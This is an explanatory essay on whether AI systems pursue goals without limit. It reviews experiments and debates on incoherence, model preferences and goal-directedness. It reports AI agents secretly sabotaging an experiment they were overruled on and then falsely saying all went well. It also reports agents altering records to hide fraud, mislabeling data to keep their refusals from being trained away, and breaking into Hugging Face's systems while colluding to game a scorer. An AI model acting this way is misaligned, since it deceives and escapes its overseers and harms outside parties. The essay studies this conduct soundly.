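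Averaging several answers reduces incoherence. If a model answers 8 or 12 with equal probability, its answers have a variance of 4, while the average of four independent answers has a variance of 1. This works for a quiz, but not for actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

### What the score means for a coding agent

The scoring of the coding tasks is worth working through, because it changes how the results look. Each software test counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the model passes a particular test in a share p of its runs, the bias is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so for that test

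incoherence = p(1 − p) ÷ [(1 − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p

A test that the model passes 90% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 0.9, and one it passes 10% of the time has 0.1. On a single test, the incoherence of the model's errors rises as the model improves, so high incoherence is not clear evidence that the model is disordered.

The formula also shows that the result about length is not trivial. One reader objected online that everybody makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but on a single test, more mistakes mean *lower* incoherence. Incoherence rises on longer tasks only if a typical failure falls on a test that the model passes in many of its other runs. The result therefore suggests that the models often had the ability to do the task but went wrong along the way.

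### Dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues suggest that this is to be expected because a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes over time according to a rule, like that of a pendulum or the weather. Each token the model writes changes the text from which it computes the next. This process is not by itself directed at an outcome. Developers have to train the model to act as an optimiser, just as they have to train it to do what people want, and Hägele and colleagues think it is unclear which kind of training will work more reliably as models grow.

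Hägele and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training networks to imitate an optimiser that moved downhill in fixed-length steps to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers and learned from 20,000 of these descents. Each network then had to descend on its own from 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

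Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper also argues, more abstractly, that among all possible dynamical systems, those that optimise some fixed quantity have "measure zero", which means that a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic on LessWrong answers with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, yet training produces them all the time, because nobody picks language models at random. This reply seems decisive. The paper's argument still supports the weaker claim that making a model into an optimiser takes considerable effort, but the critic points out that AI companies are making that effort when they train models to solve difficult problems over long periods.

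Hägele and colleagues infer from their results that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They do not think this makes AI safe, and they expect consistent errors to matter a great deal when developers train a model towards a badly chosen target. They believe their own tasks did not involve such targets.

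### Is this what people mean by coherence?

The LessWrong critic mainly objects to the word "incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever makes an error, but its incoherence is close to 1 because nearly all its error is variance. That score is no reason to think the model could not pursue a harmful plan. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an incoherence of 0.

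Another reader added that randomness is sometimes the best policy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves as much as possible, choosing each at random a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

A co-author of the study replied in the comments, agreeing that the term had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study had not examined how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The co-author also accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, particularly for superintelligence, and promised a revision. A later version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

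A machine can be incoherent across runs and still fit the paperclip scenario. If it pursued paperclips to the end in one run and postage stamps to the end in the next, its incoherence across runs would be high, but every run would be a catastrophe. A commenter who partly defended the study thought such a machine would be unstable, because if it lost track of its goal between runs, it would probably also lose track from one day to the next and act erratically. That is plausible for a system that must keep track of its goal without a written record, but less so for an agent that saves the goal to a file and rereads it each morning.

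The same commenter explained why the study could still bear on AI risk. Many arguments for that risk assume that a system's skills will carry over to new situations better than its intended goal does. Such a system should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did, so scattered failures are some evidence against the assumption. The commenter called this extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI. The critic was not persuaded and replied that a model hiding its real aims might look incoherent but friendly as long as anyone was measuring it.

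A second critic accepted the definition for the sake of argument but questioned the experiments. On many multiple-choice questions, short reasoning can make only one or two answers look plausible, while long reasoning could lead to almost any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model was used. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out, because the effect would come from the question itself. The correlation between length and incoherence would still be real, but it might be due more to the questions than to the models. The objection applies less obviously to the software repairs and the imitation optimiser, where incoherence also rose with the number of steps.

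The study is decent evidence that 2025 models get confused on long tasks. It provides little evidence about whether they pursue a goal without limit, because a model had almost nothing to gain in these tasks once it had the right answer.

### Do models have stable preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found evidence that language models prefer some outcomes to others, although scattered answers might suggest that they have no particular preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible situations, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between two at a time. They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, since the order can affect the answer.

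A consistent ranking has no cycles, such as choosing a parrot over a bicycle, a bicycle over a holiday, and a holiday over a parrot. Choosing at random in all three comparisons would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. They treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

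P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the mean for x is 1 higher than the other mean and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The fit was better for larger models. They also followed the rule for expected utility more closely, since the value they placed on a gamble was nearer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible results.

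Shah showed that for any behaviour there is a utility function that fits it. This result is more informative because the team had to fit a very large number of comparisons using a single number for each outcome, with some allowance for noise, and they checked the accuracy of the fit on test data.

They also tested whether models act on these utilities when answering open-ended questions rather than choosing between two options. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with their highest utility in more than 60% of such questions. This is a strong tendency, but a strict maximiser with those utilities would do so every time.

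The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues combine repeated answers into probabilities, which averages out the variation that Hägele and colleagues measure. A model can rank options clearly on average and still answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

The forced choice is the weakest part of the method. A model that is indifferent between two outcomes must still answer "A" or "B", so any slight habit can look like a preference. This matters for the study's most striking claim, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly, but they consider the pattern of choices more revealing. In a 2025 study of cultural preferences, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that a model's apparent preferences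 could change a great deal with the format of the question, and warned that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture.

Suppose the rankings are real. They still leave open how far a model would go to get what it ranks highest. For different quantities N of the same good, Mazeika and colleagues found that the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

often fitted very well. On this curve, going from 10 units to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Like the square roots that favoured an even split of resources, the curve has no ceiling when a is positive, but it summarises answers about the quantities in the questions, and no model had to do anything to obtain them.

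Larger models tended to rank an outcome lower if it gave an AI coercive power over others, which is the opposite of what a limitless maximiser should do. But they were also less accepting of futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. A fanatical optimiser would resist such a change, though Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show current models actively resisting it.

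### Do models try as hard as they can?

A fanatical optimiser would put everything it had into its task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of that. Their score compares a model's actual result with the result it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

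goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and that a model is able to reach 18 cm but reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm that its abilities allow above the random average. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1 on this measure, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' measure would penalise it for lacking skill.

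Everitt and colleagues first gave a model each part of the task separately to find out what it could do. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure the blocks as often as it liked. Each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement is off by about 0.8 cm and the average of 16 measurements by about 0.2 cm, so a builder who cared only about the tower's height would keep measuring.

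Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and built worse towers than it could have.

Most of the models failed to use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. They scored very highly on a task that involved planning and then building two towers of similar height, but seemed to fall a little short when they had to gather information first. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, while telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance.

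These low scores are evidence against the idea that language models devote their full effort to any goal they are given. But the models date from early 2025, and the researchers excluded those that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the environment's replies. The score also measures only how fully a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to answer briefly and finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing another goal. They compare this with animals, which always weigh an explicit goal against a background need such as saving energy.

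A high score would not have shown fanaticism either. A perfectly diligent builder scores 1 and stops when the tower is standing.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent by changing its surroundings. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks where it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. Its performance was affected by harder tasks and by irrelevant features that resembled a goal. A single-minded agent would move towards such a decoy only if it mistook the decoy for its goal, so this behaviour looks like confusion.

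### Goals that should switch off

Unlike these tests, the BioBlue tests, which Roland Pihlakas and colleagues published in 2025, were designed to catch a model that does too much. They gave language models simple simulated tasks based on biology and economics. In some, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature. In others, it had to balance several goals, each with diminishing returns.

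The models often began well, and in some runs they behaved sensibly to the end. In other runs, after a long period of success, they drifted into increasing one quantity without regard to its target or the other goals, and they usually did not recover.

Of the language model experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to showing a goal pursued without limit. It is a particular problem for the view that a system given modest instructions will behave modestly, because the instructions were modest and the models had shown that they could follow them. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that the failures are too systematic to be merely a loss of context, since the models drifted towards maximising a single quantity rather than behaving at random.

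A less dramatic explanation is that language models tend to continue patterns in their input text, and a long record of similar actions is a pattern. A model that repeats "increase" fifty times may therefore look like a maximiser without comparing any outcomes. Everitt and colleagues noticed that weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, and warned that they could not tell habit from deliberate effort by counting measurements.

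Researchers could distinguish a maximiser from a model stuck in a habit by changing the simulation partway through, so that the repeated action lowered the quantity and another action raised it. A maximiser would switch to the other action, while a model stuck in a habit would carry on as before. Until somebody finds that models in this state switch, the behaviour is better evidence of a dangerous kind of drift than of a goal with no limit. A runaway system may do as much harm either way, though a simple check on its recent actions would probably stop a habit more easily than a plan.

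### Agents in simulated workplaces

Agents in 2026 work for much longer and with more freedom than the models that stacked blocks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed recent models in fictional jobs where they could read files, send messages and change code. An automated auditor ran each scenario 20 times per model, and another language model classified what happened.

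These rates do not estimate how often models misbehave in real use, because the researchers were looking for failures and often adjusted a scenario until it produced one in a particular model. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%.

In the first scenario, the agent works for an AI laboratory whose team is about to run an experiment. The agent objected out of concern for the welfare of AI systems, but the team overruled it. In the second, the agent assists a company founder who wants to hide a payment to himself from his investors. The table shows how many runs, out of 20, selected models secretly interfered with the experiment, interfered but told the team, or altered the company's records in a way that could hide the evidence.

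| Model | Secret interference | Open interference | Altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret interference was deliberate. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, the agent reasoned that the team would notice open resistance and restart the experiment, so it chose a hidden way to defeat it and then reported that all had gone well. The agent pursued one narrow outcome against instructions and with some skill, but it admitted what it had done when the project leader later asked direct questions. A single-goal maximiser would have had reason to keep lying if lying protected the result.

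The same model said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It secretly interfered about as often when it said this as when it didn't. The samples are too small to establish whether it would have behaved the same way in a real laboratory.

The fraud scenario mostly shows a different problem, that a model does what its user asks when it should refuse. It also shows how much one model's behaviour can vary. GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs, and in one of these it refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run it declined to send investors a misleading notice. In another it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. No single goal explains this behaviour very well. The variation resembles the scattered errors that Hägele and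 colleagues measured, but each of these runs could have done serious damage.

### Choosing an answer for its consequences

In the most controlled experiment in Lynch and colleagues' study, a model had to give a single answer rather than carry out a long task. It had to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example to avoid helping with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

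Only the stated use of the labels changed. In one version, developers would use the "non-compliant" examples to train such refusals out of future models, and Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. In a second version, developers would train against the "compliant" examples, so the wrong label would no longer protect the refusals, and the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the same change cut the rate from 74.4% to 3.3%.

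The transcripts and the correct label were identical in both versions, so the difference must come from the stated consequences. Some of the written reasoning supports this, because the judge acknowledges the refusal and then objects to what an honest label would do to future models. This is good evidence that a current language model can choose an output for its effect on the world outside the task, which a conventional chess engine never does. Models from other companies did this much less, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to defend.

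The effect also had limits. When the instructions defined "non-compliant" more strictly, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in only 6.7% of attempts. In most of the others it gave no valid label, usually because it openly refused. When the researchers kept the original definition but added an official option to decline, its wrong labels fell to 4.4%. Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts with that option. These models sometimes gave wrong labels to protect something, but a clearer rule or an option to decline was usually enough to stop them. A system that used every available means would have tried to get around both.

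### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was real, and nobody had asked the agents to carry it out. According to OpenAI's early account, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a benchmark.

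METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, then investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents were involved, each in a supposedly separate environment. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days working together to try to make the scoring system accept the cheating. In its August 2026 report, METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be aimed more at understanding how the scorer worked than at stealing answers.

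The agents pursued a narrow task, getting a good result in an evaluation, far past its proper bounds, and treated the company's computers as a means to that result. Confusion is a poor explanation for this behaviour, since the agents worked together on one problem for several days. Many people had expected the danger to come from machines with much grander goals.

It is harder to say whether the pursuit had any limit. The agents kept going after they had a method of cheating, but the scorer might still have rejected it, so their persistence doesn't show that nothing would have satisfied them. Similarly, the machine that had to make 100 paperclips was never quite certain that it had finished. An agent that would stop at a confirmed pass can still do enormous damage while it tries to get the confirmation. The reported behaviour fits such an agent at least as well as it fits a limitless maximiser,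 and nobody can observe what the agents would have done after the scorer had accepted their work.

By METR's count, about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. At least one agent worked out that another was probably uploading harmful material, judged this to be malicious and decided to take no part. It is hard to see why an agent maximising its score by any available means would have refused help with the scorer.

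According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to examine the most serious ones. It asks what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Researchers may not be able to answer these questions from the transcripts alone, because an agent that values a high score for its own sake and an agent that repeats what training rewarded in earlier evaluations could both spend a week attacking a scorer. The two agents would differ in what they did when there was no score to earn, and in how easily further training could change them.

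## Does greater capability push systems towards limitless goal pursuit?

People who worry about limitless maximisers mostly worry about machines that do not exist yet. A defender of that worry, replying to *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment*, wrote that it concerns systems that can reshape the world on their own as humans do, only more powerfully. In this view, the worry was never about the best models of the day, or about the scripted opponents in a shooting game, which are also technically AI systems. That seems fair, but it means that tests of existing models cannot settle the matter. We also need reasons to expect development to lead towards limitless goal pursuit, or away from it.

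### Deleted before it pays

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that development leads away from limitless goal pursuit, because people make AI by trial and error and discard what misbehaves. The critic imagined a system that runs a paint factory and experiments with ways to produce more red paint. It cuts off a security guard's arm, finds that this yields plenty of red liquid, and does the same to several other guards. Its owners then remove and delete it, which ends that line of systems, so the extra "paint" brings it no benefit.

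The critic pictured the possible strategies as a landscape, where height stands for the reward a system eventually gets. A little hidden wrongdoing can increase the reward, and the critic accepted that trial and error will often find it. Killing everybody might bring the highest reward, since nobody would be left to interfere. A "deletion valley" separates these two strategies. In the valley, a system does enough harm for people to notice but is too weak to defeat them. A system that improves by small steps would have to cross this valley, and people would delete it on the way.

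Systems that let people switch them off, by contrast, get more computing power and more successors. The critic compared this to dog breeding, which produced docile animals because people chose which dogs had puppies. If such a system later became strong enough to overthrow humanity, it would still have the habits it formed when it was too weak to do so. A rule against ever killing more than a certain number of people would also be simpler to learn than the same rule with an exception for killing all eight billion.

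The critic said this assumes that AI improves fairly slowly and that taking over the world is not trivially easy. A system that went straight from being able to kill one person to being able to conquer the world would skip the valley.

Even if both assumptions hold, the valley mainly stops a search that has to try a strategy to find out how well it works. A system that can predict results doesn't need to cut off an arm to learn that its owners would object and delete it. It could foresee this, behave well for years and act only when it expected to win. The critic thought a fanatical system would tend to rebel too early. That is plausible for the first few, but we can't count on every such system to misjudge its chances.

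Punishing a model for deception may also teach it something its developers did not intend. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave the example of a model that cheats on a programming task by writing code that only handles the specific tests its developers use. It also alters some financial records to make its earnings look better. The developers notice the code and give the model a negative reward, but they miss the altered records. The model stops cheating on the tests, but it has still received a positive reward for altering the records, so it may have learned which kinds of deception people catch.

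Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought it somewhat perverse that punishing a behaviour would make a system better at hiding it, since reinforcement learning usually moves a system towards what its trainers want. Cotra agreed that the visible behaviour would improve, but questioned whether the model had become more honest or more careful about hiding the behaviour. She said that people have different intuitions about which change training produces more easily.

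The critic also listed cases where the valley disappears because people reward overreach, whether out of extreme aims or greed. A dictator might train a military AI on steadily larger massacres, or a company might look away while its AI sabotages competitors and the share price rises.

### Fred and Charlie

The critic compared two imaginary AIs to show why a fanatic would also be a poor product. Fred is a fanatic who always wants the best possible result for one fixed goal, while Charlie's goals can change and he accepts results that are good enough. A shopkeeper asks each which storefront colour would appeal most to customers. Charlie spends a few days on research and recommends light green. Fred spends a year on simulations and finds an exact shade that is 2% more appealing.

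Suppose, with invented numbers, that Charlie's colour earns his client's shop an extra £1,000 a day from the third day, and Fred's earns his client's shop an extra £1,020 a day from the end of the year. By the time Fred answers, Charlie's client is £362,000 ahead. Fred's client then gains £20 a day and needs almost 50 years to catch up.

This is a good argument against Fred, who loses because his utility function leaves out time, but it is a weak one against maximisers in general. A system that maximised the shop's income would count the income lost by waiting and stop searching after a few days, much as Charlie does.

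The critic's other example is harder to answer. An AI that makes red paint learns that its developers will soon replace it with a version that makes blue paint. Charlie doesn't mind, so he accepts the upgrade and makes blue paint with more computing power. For Fred, the upgrade would end any hope of filling the universe with red paint, so he has to rebel even if he will almost certainly fail. The paperclip maximiser resisted its operators at odds of a thousand to one for the same reason. Fred can't wait for a better opportunity, because the upgraded version won't want red paint. Developers who often change their systems' goals would therefore tend to expose fanatics while they are still weak.

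Another writer on LessWrong made a related case for homeostatic agents, whose drives switch off once their needs are met. Such an agent might write articles to earn money for water, and stop when it has enough. It could still betray a partner, but the partner can see when this is likely, for example when water is short. A paperclip maximiser might cooperate for decades and then turn on its partner for 0.01% more paperclips. If people and other machines prefer partners they can predict, homeostatic agents should do better than maximisers.

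One commenter replied that a maximiser can imitate a moderate agent with little loss, since it only has to act differently when a rare opportunity comes along. Another asked whether the homeostatic agent also tries to prevent *future* shortages. If it does, the commenter thought, it is effectively a maximiser. An agent that wants to minimise its chance of ever going thirsty can always build one more reservoir, just as the machine with 100 paperclips could always check them once more.

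The defender of homeostatic agents answered that the drive could have a threshold, so that the agent would act only when it predicted a shortage worse than some acceptable level. This seems enough to avoid the endless reservoirs. It leaves open whether such an agent could protect itself from rivals without a threshold. Another commenter worried that opponents could exploit the agent's limits because they would know exactly what it ignores.

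### Why would the goal be fixed?

Fred's troubles come from having a goal that never changes. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist asked why anyone expects advanced AI to have such a goal. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what human minds can.) Writers on AI risk often imagine what nostalgebraist calls a wrapper. The wrapper surrounds abilities such as playing chess, planning, or guessing what people think. It holds one final goal and selects which abilities to use for it, and nothing inside the wrapper can alter the goal.

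The wrapper does not explain a system's abilities. The goal "maximise paperclips" does not help a system win at chess, so its chess ability has to come from elsewhere. Humans became far more capable than other apes without having a wrapper, and our goals change over time, often with our approval. nostalgebraist asked, "Why can't AGI be like me?", and saw no example of natural selection or gradient descent producing a wrapper.

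The answer matters because a system without a wrapper might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion. nostalgebraist thought such a system could still displace humans as the dominant species, but that this would be less bad than the certain catastrophe a wrapper with the wrong goal would bring.

Defenders commonly reply that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, a system with a utility function has reason to keep it. But nostalgebraist had already granted this point. The argument explains why a wrapper would last once it existed, but not how it would arise.

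Another reply does try to explain how a fixed goal could arise. Suppose Alice becomes a werewolf at every full moon and then wants quite different things. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The two might also agree on a compromise that both will always follow, since otherwise each wastes effort undoing the other's work. A sufficiently capable mind with changing goals might stabilise them in the same way.

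The story needs goals that conflict sharply and a mind that can rewrite itself. Many changes of goal aren't like this. Someone who loves football at twenty may love gardening at fifty, usually without having tried to prevent the change. One later reader of *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* thought any general pull towards a fixed goal would be tiny compared with the pull towards goals that people deliberately train. The reader distrusted arguments that predict an AI's behaviour regardless of its training data, because that data has mattered enormously for every system so far.

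Yudkowsky has described how he thinks a fixed goal might arise. A company trains a research AI to obey orders safely. When somebody suggests slowing down, somebody else points out that China and Russia have stolen a copy of the code. Parts of the system begin to modify other parts, and it eventually settles into maximising some utility function that grew out of its training signal. The best arrangement of matter for that function might happen to be a tiny molecule shaped like a paperclip. He considers the story about an AI in a paperclip factory a distortion of his example. In his version, nobody orders unlimited paperclips, so there is no need to explain why anyone would be foolish enough to do so. But his version has many steps, and nostalgebraist doubts the one in which the system settles into expected utility maximisation.

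In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo suggested a more gradual process, in which simple learned habits may combine into larger parts, which combine in turn and become more goal-directed at each level. This could give a system something like a top-level goal without anybody installing a wrapper. How firmly the system would hold that goal, or how far it would go to achieve it, would depend on how the parts fit together.

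A system whose goals keep changing could also be dangerous. Money, computing power and staying in operation are useful for most goals, so the system might keep pursuing them even as its goals changed. One participant in the discussion of nostalgebraist's question made this point, and thought that writers assume a fixed goal mainly because it is easier to analyse.

### Losing money in a circle

Some defenders think there is a mathematical reason for the pressure that nostalgebraist could not find. gsastry, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, summarised their argument that an agent is less capable in an important sense if others can exploit its inconsistent preferences, and that advanced agents should therefore behave more like ideal ones.

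Suppose an agent prefers a green mug to a red one, a blue mug to a green one, and a red mug to a blue one. It will pay £1 to swap any mug for one it prefers. It starts with a red mug and £100, and meets a trader who has the other two.

| Trade | Mug afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Pays £1 to swap red for green | Green | £99 |
| Pays £1 to swap green for blue | Blue | £98 |
| Pays £1 to swap blue for red | Red | £97 |

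The agent has its original mug back and is £3 poorer. After 33 rounds it will have £1 left. Economists call this a money pump.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, it chooses as though it were maximising expected utility. One condition, transitivity, forbids cycles like the one with the mugs. Another, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. According to the coherence argument, an agent that breaks any of these conditions will lose out as the mug owner did. On this view, capable agents will avoid such losses, so they will be expected utility maximisers.

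The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, but did not prove that all other agents lose money needlessly. Thornley focused particularly on completeness, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference between a legal job at £40,000 and a job in an orchestra. If they were exactly indifferent, raising the legal salary to £41,000 should make them choose law, but often it doesn't, even though they prefer the higher salary for the same work.

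This person can avoid being exploited by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Without that rule, they could give up the legal job at £41,000 for the orchestra, then give up the orchestra for the legal job at £40,000, and end up £1,000 a year worse off. With the rule, they would reject the job at £40,000 because they had already given up the one at £41,000. The trader then makes no money, even though the person's preferences are still incomplete and so no utility function represents them in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

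A defender could answer that the rule makes the person behave, from then on, as if they preferred the orchestra to the £40,000 job. This is true only of someone who has already turned down the better legal job. Someone with the same preferences who never received that offer could still take either job. The objection therefore seems sound against the claim that capable agents can be mathematically proven to have to maximise. It does not show that agents with incomplete preferences will be common, or that their preferences will stay incomplete.

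The step from maximising to danger has a gap too. Shah had shown that some utility function fits any behaviour, even a robot that only twitches, and *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* extends his point to systems that do something useful. Take a ruthless trading program that cares only about profit, and build another agent that judges its actions by comparison:

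- If the ruthless program would make a legal trade, the agent scores 1 for making the same trade and 0 for anything else.
- If the ruthless program would break the law, the agent scores 1 for doing nothing and 0 for anything else.

This agent maximises its utility perfectly and trades as well as the law allows. It has no reason to take over a bank, because extra money does not raise its utility.

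The hard part is building a safer agent. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* suggests training the ruthless program first, then training an imitator that leaves out the unacceptable actions. This would very roughly double the cost of training, and it would come too late if the ruthless program were dangerous before anyone could copy it. Another method, MONA, rewards an agent for the immediate result of an action and for an overseer's approval of it, so that the agent does not learn to set up a reward many steps later. The post's pseudonymous writer, "deep", thinks safer agents are achievable and that the dispute is about how much money and time they will take. They might take an extra trillion dollars and three years, or ten trillion dollars and ten years.

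Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, doubted that an inconsistent agent would necessarily become more consistent by correcting itself. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices reasons to rank oranges both above and below pears, so it rates them equally. It now rates bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences remain inconsistent. Grace did not know how often this would happen. She argued that any pressure towards consistency has limited strength, and that nobody has measured whether it would turn a particular system into a maximiser within a relevant time.

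### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made an argument in 2023 that does not depend on theorems. He claimed that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting things in a behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. He thought it was no coincidence that the language models of the time were poor at long tasks and didn't seem to want much.

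An AI that has to open a restaurant might find that the landlord has withdrawn, the oven won't fit through the door and the chef has taken another job. Nobody can list all such problems in advance, so a system that follows fixed steps will fail at one of them. To succeed, a system must keep finding new ways to get the restaurant open. This is close to Flint's test of whether a system returns to a target after a disturbance, and the connection with capability seems hard to deny. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were more capable and more persistent than the models Soares had in mind.

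A system that wants something in this sense can still finish. Once the restaurant opens, the system has no obstacles left to overcome. A system can also be very persistent about one kind of obstacle and give way at once to another. A good builder will work around bad weather and late deliveries for months, but stops when the client cancels the project. Soares's claim gives us good reason to expect persistence from systems that do long tasks, but it doesn't settle whether they will treat their operators' instructions as one more obstacle.

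Grace distinguished utility maximisers from what she called pseudo-agents, which tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Maximising a utility function can easily lead to an interest in controlling everything, because almost any resource might help a little. She observed that everything that exists is at best a pseudo-agent, since nobody can compute the perfect choice.

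Grace's illustration begins with a thermostat. A better one adjusts the heating more cleverly, and an even better one might also open and close the windows. A system much further along this progression would upgrade the house, pay for research, influence the culture around it and build a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. As a more modest example, Grace imagined a robot that tidies a house by following an enormous number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more like a maximiser.

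One reader pointed out that reflexes fail when something unexpected happens, such as a person standing in the hallway. Customers will want a robot that copes, so its makers have an incentive to make it more goal-directed. Grace accepted that such incentives exist, because people buy goal-directed systems to avoid working out every step themselves, but she thought there were also incentives in the other direction. If strongly goal-directed systems cause trouble for their users, they will prefer something more modest, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by surprising means.

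These opposing pressures suggest that the most profitable system would be less goal-directed than it could be. Grace warned that it would probably still be more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

Short time horizons also give a system less reason to accumulate resources. Most commercial tasks take days or months, and a system that cares only about winning a timed chess game gains nothing by investing in better computers for next year. Some researchers have proposed that a person should choose the task each morning and the AI should plan only for that day. This would remove most reasons to accumulate power, although a very capable AI could still do a lot of damage with a plan that covers only one day.

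### The argument over Amodei's essay

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) brought this dispute to a much larger audience in January 2026. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned about several dangers from powerful AI but rejected the claim that it will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity. He objected to a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", and said Anthropic's researchers had found them to be far more psychologically complex. He also thought that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about its behaviour turn out to be wrong.

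"Monomaniacally" is one of the words Kennaway complained about in 2023, but Amodei used it to describe how models behave. He still thought training could produce a model that seeks power.

On LessWrong, one commenter replied that power-seeking is a well-supported pattern in economics, biology, computer security and other fields where rivals compete. The commenter argued that current AI does not show this pattern clearly because it is not very powerful. Somebody might build a strong system that does not seek power, but somebody else could then build a stronger one that does, probably with less effort. In the commenter's view, this would be true however complex a particular model's personality was.

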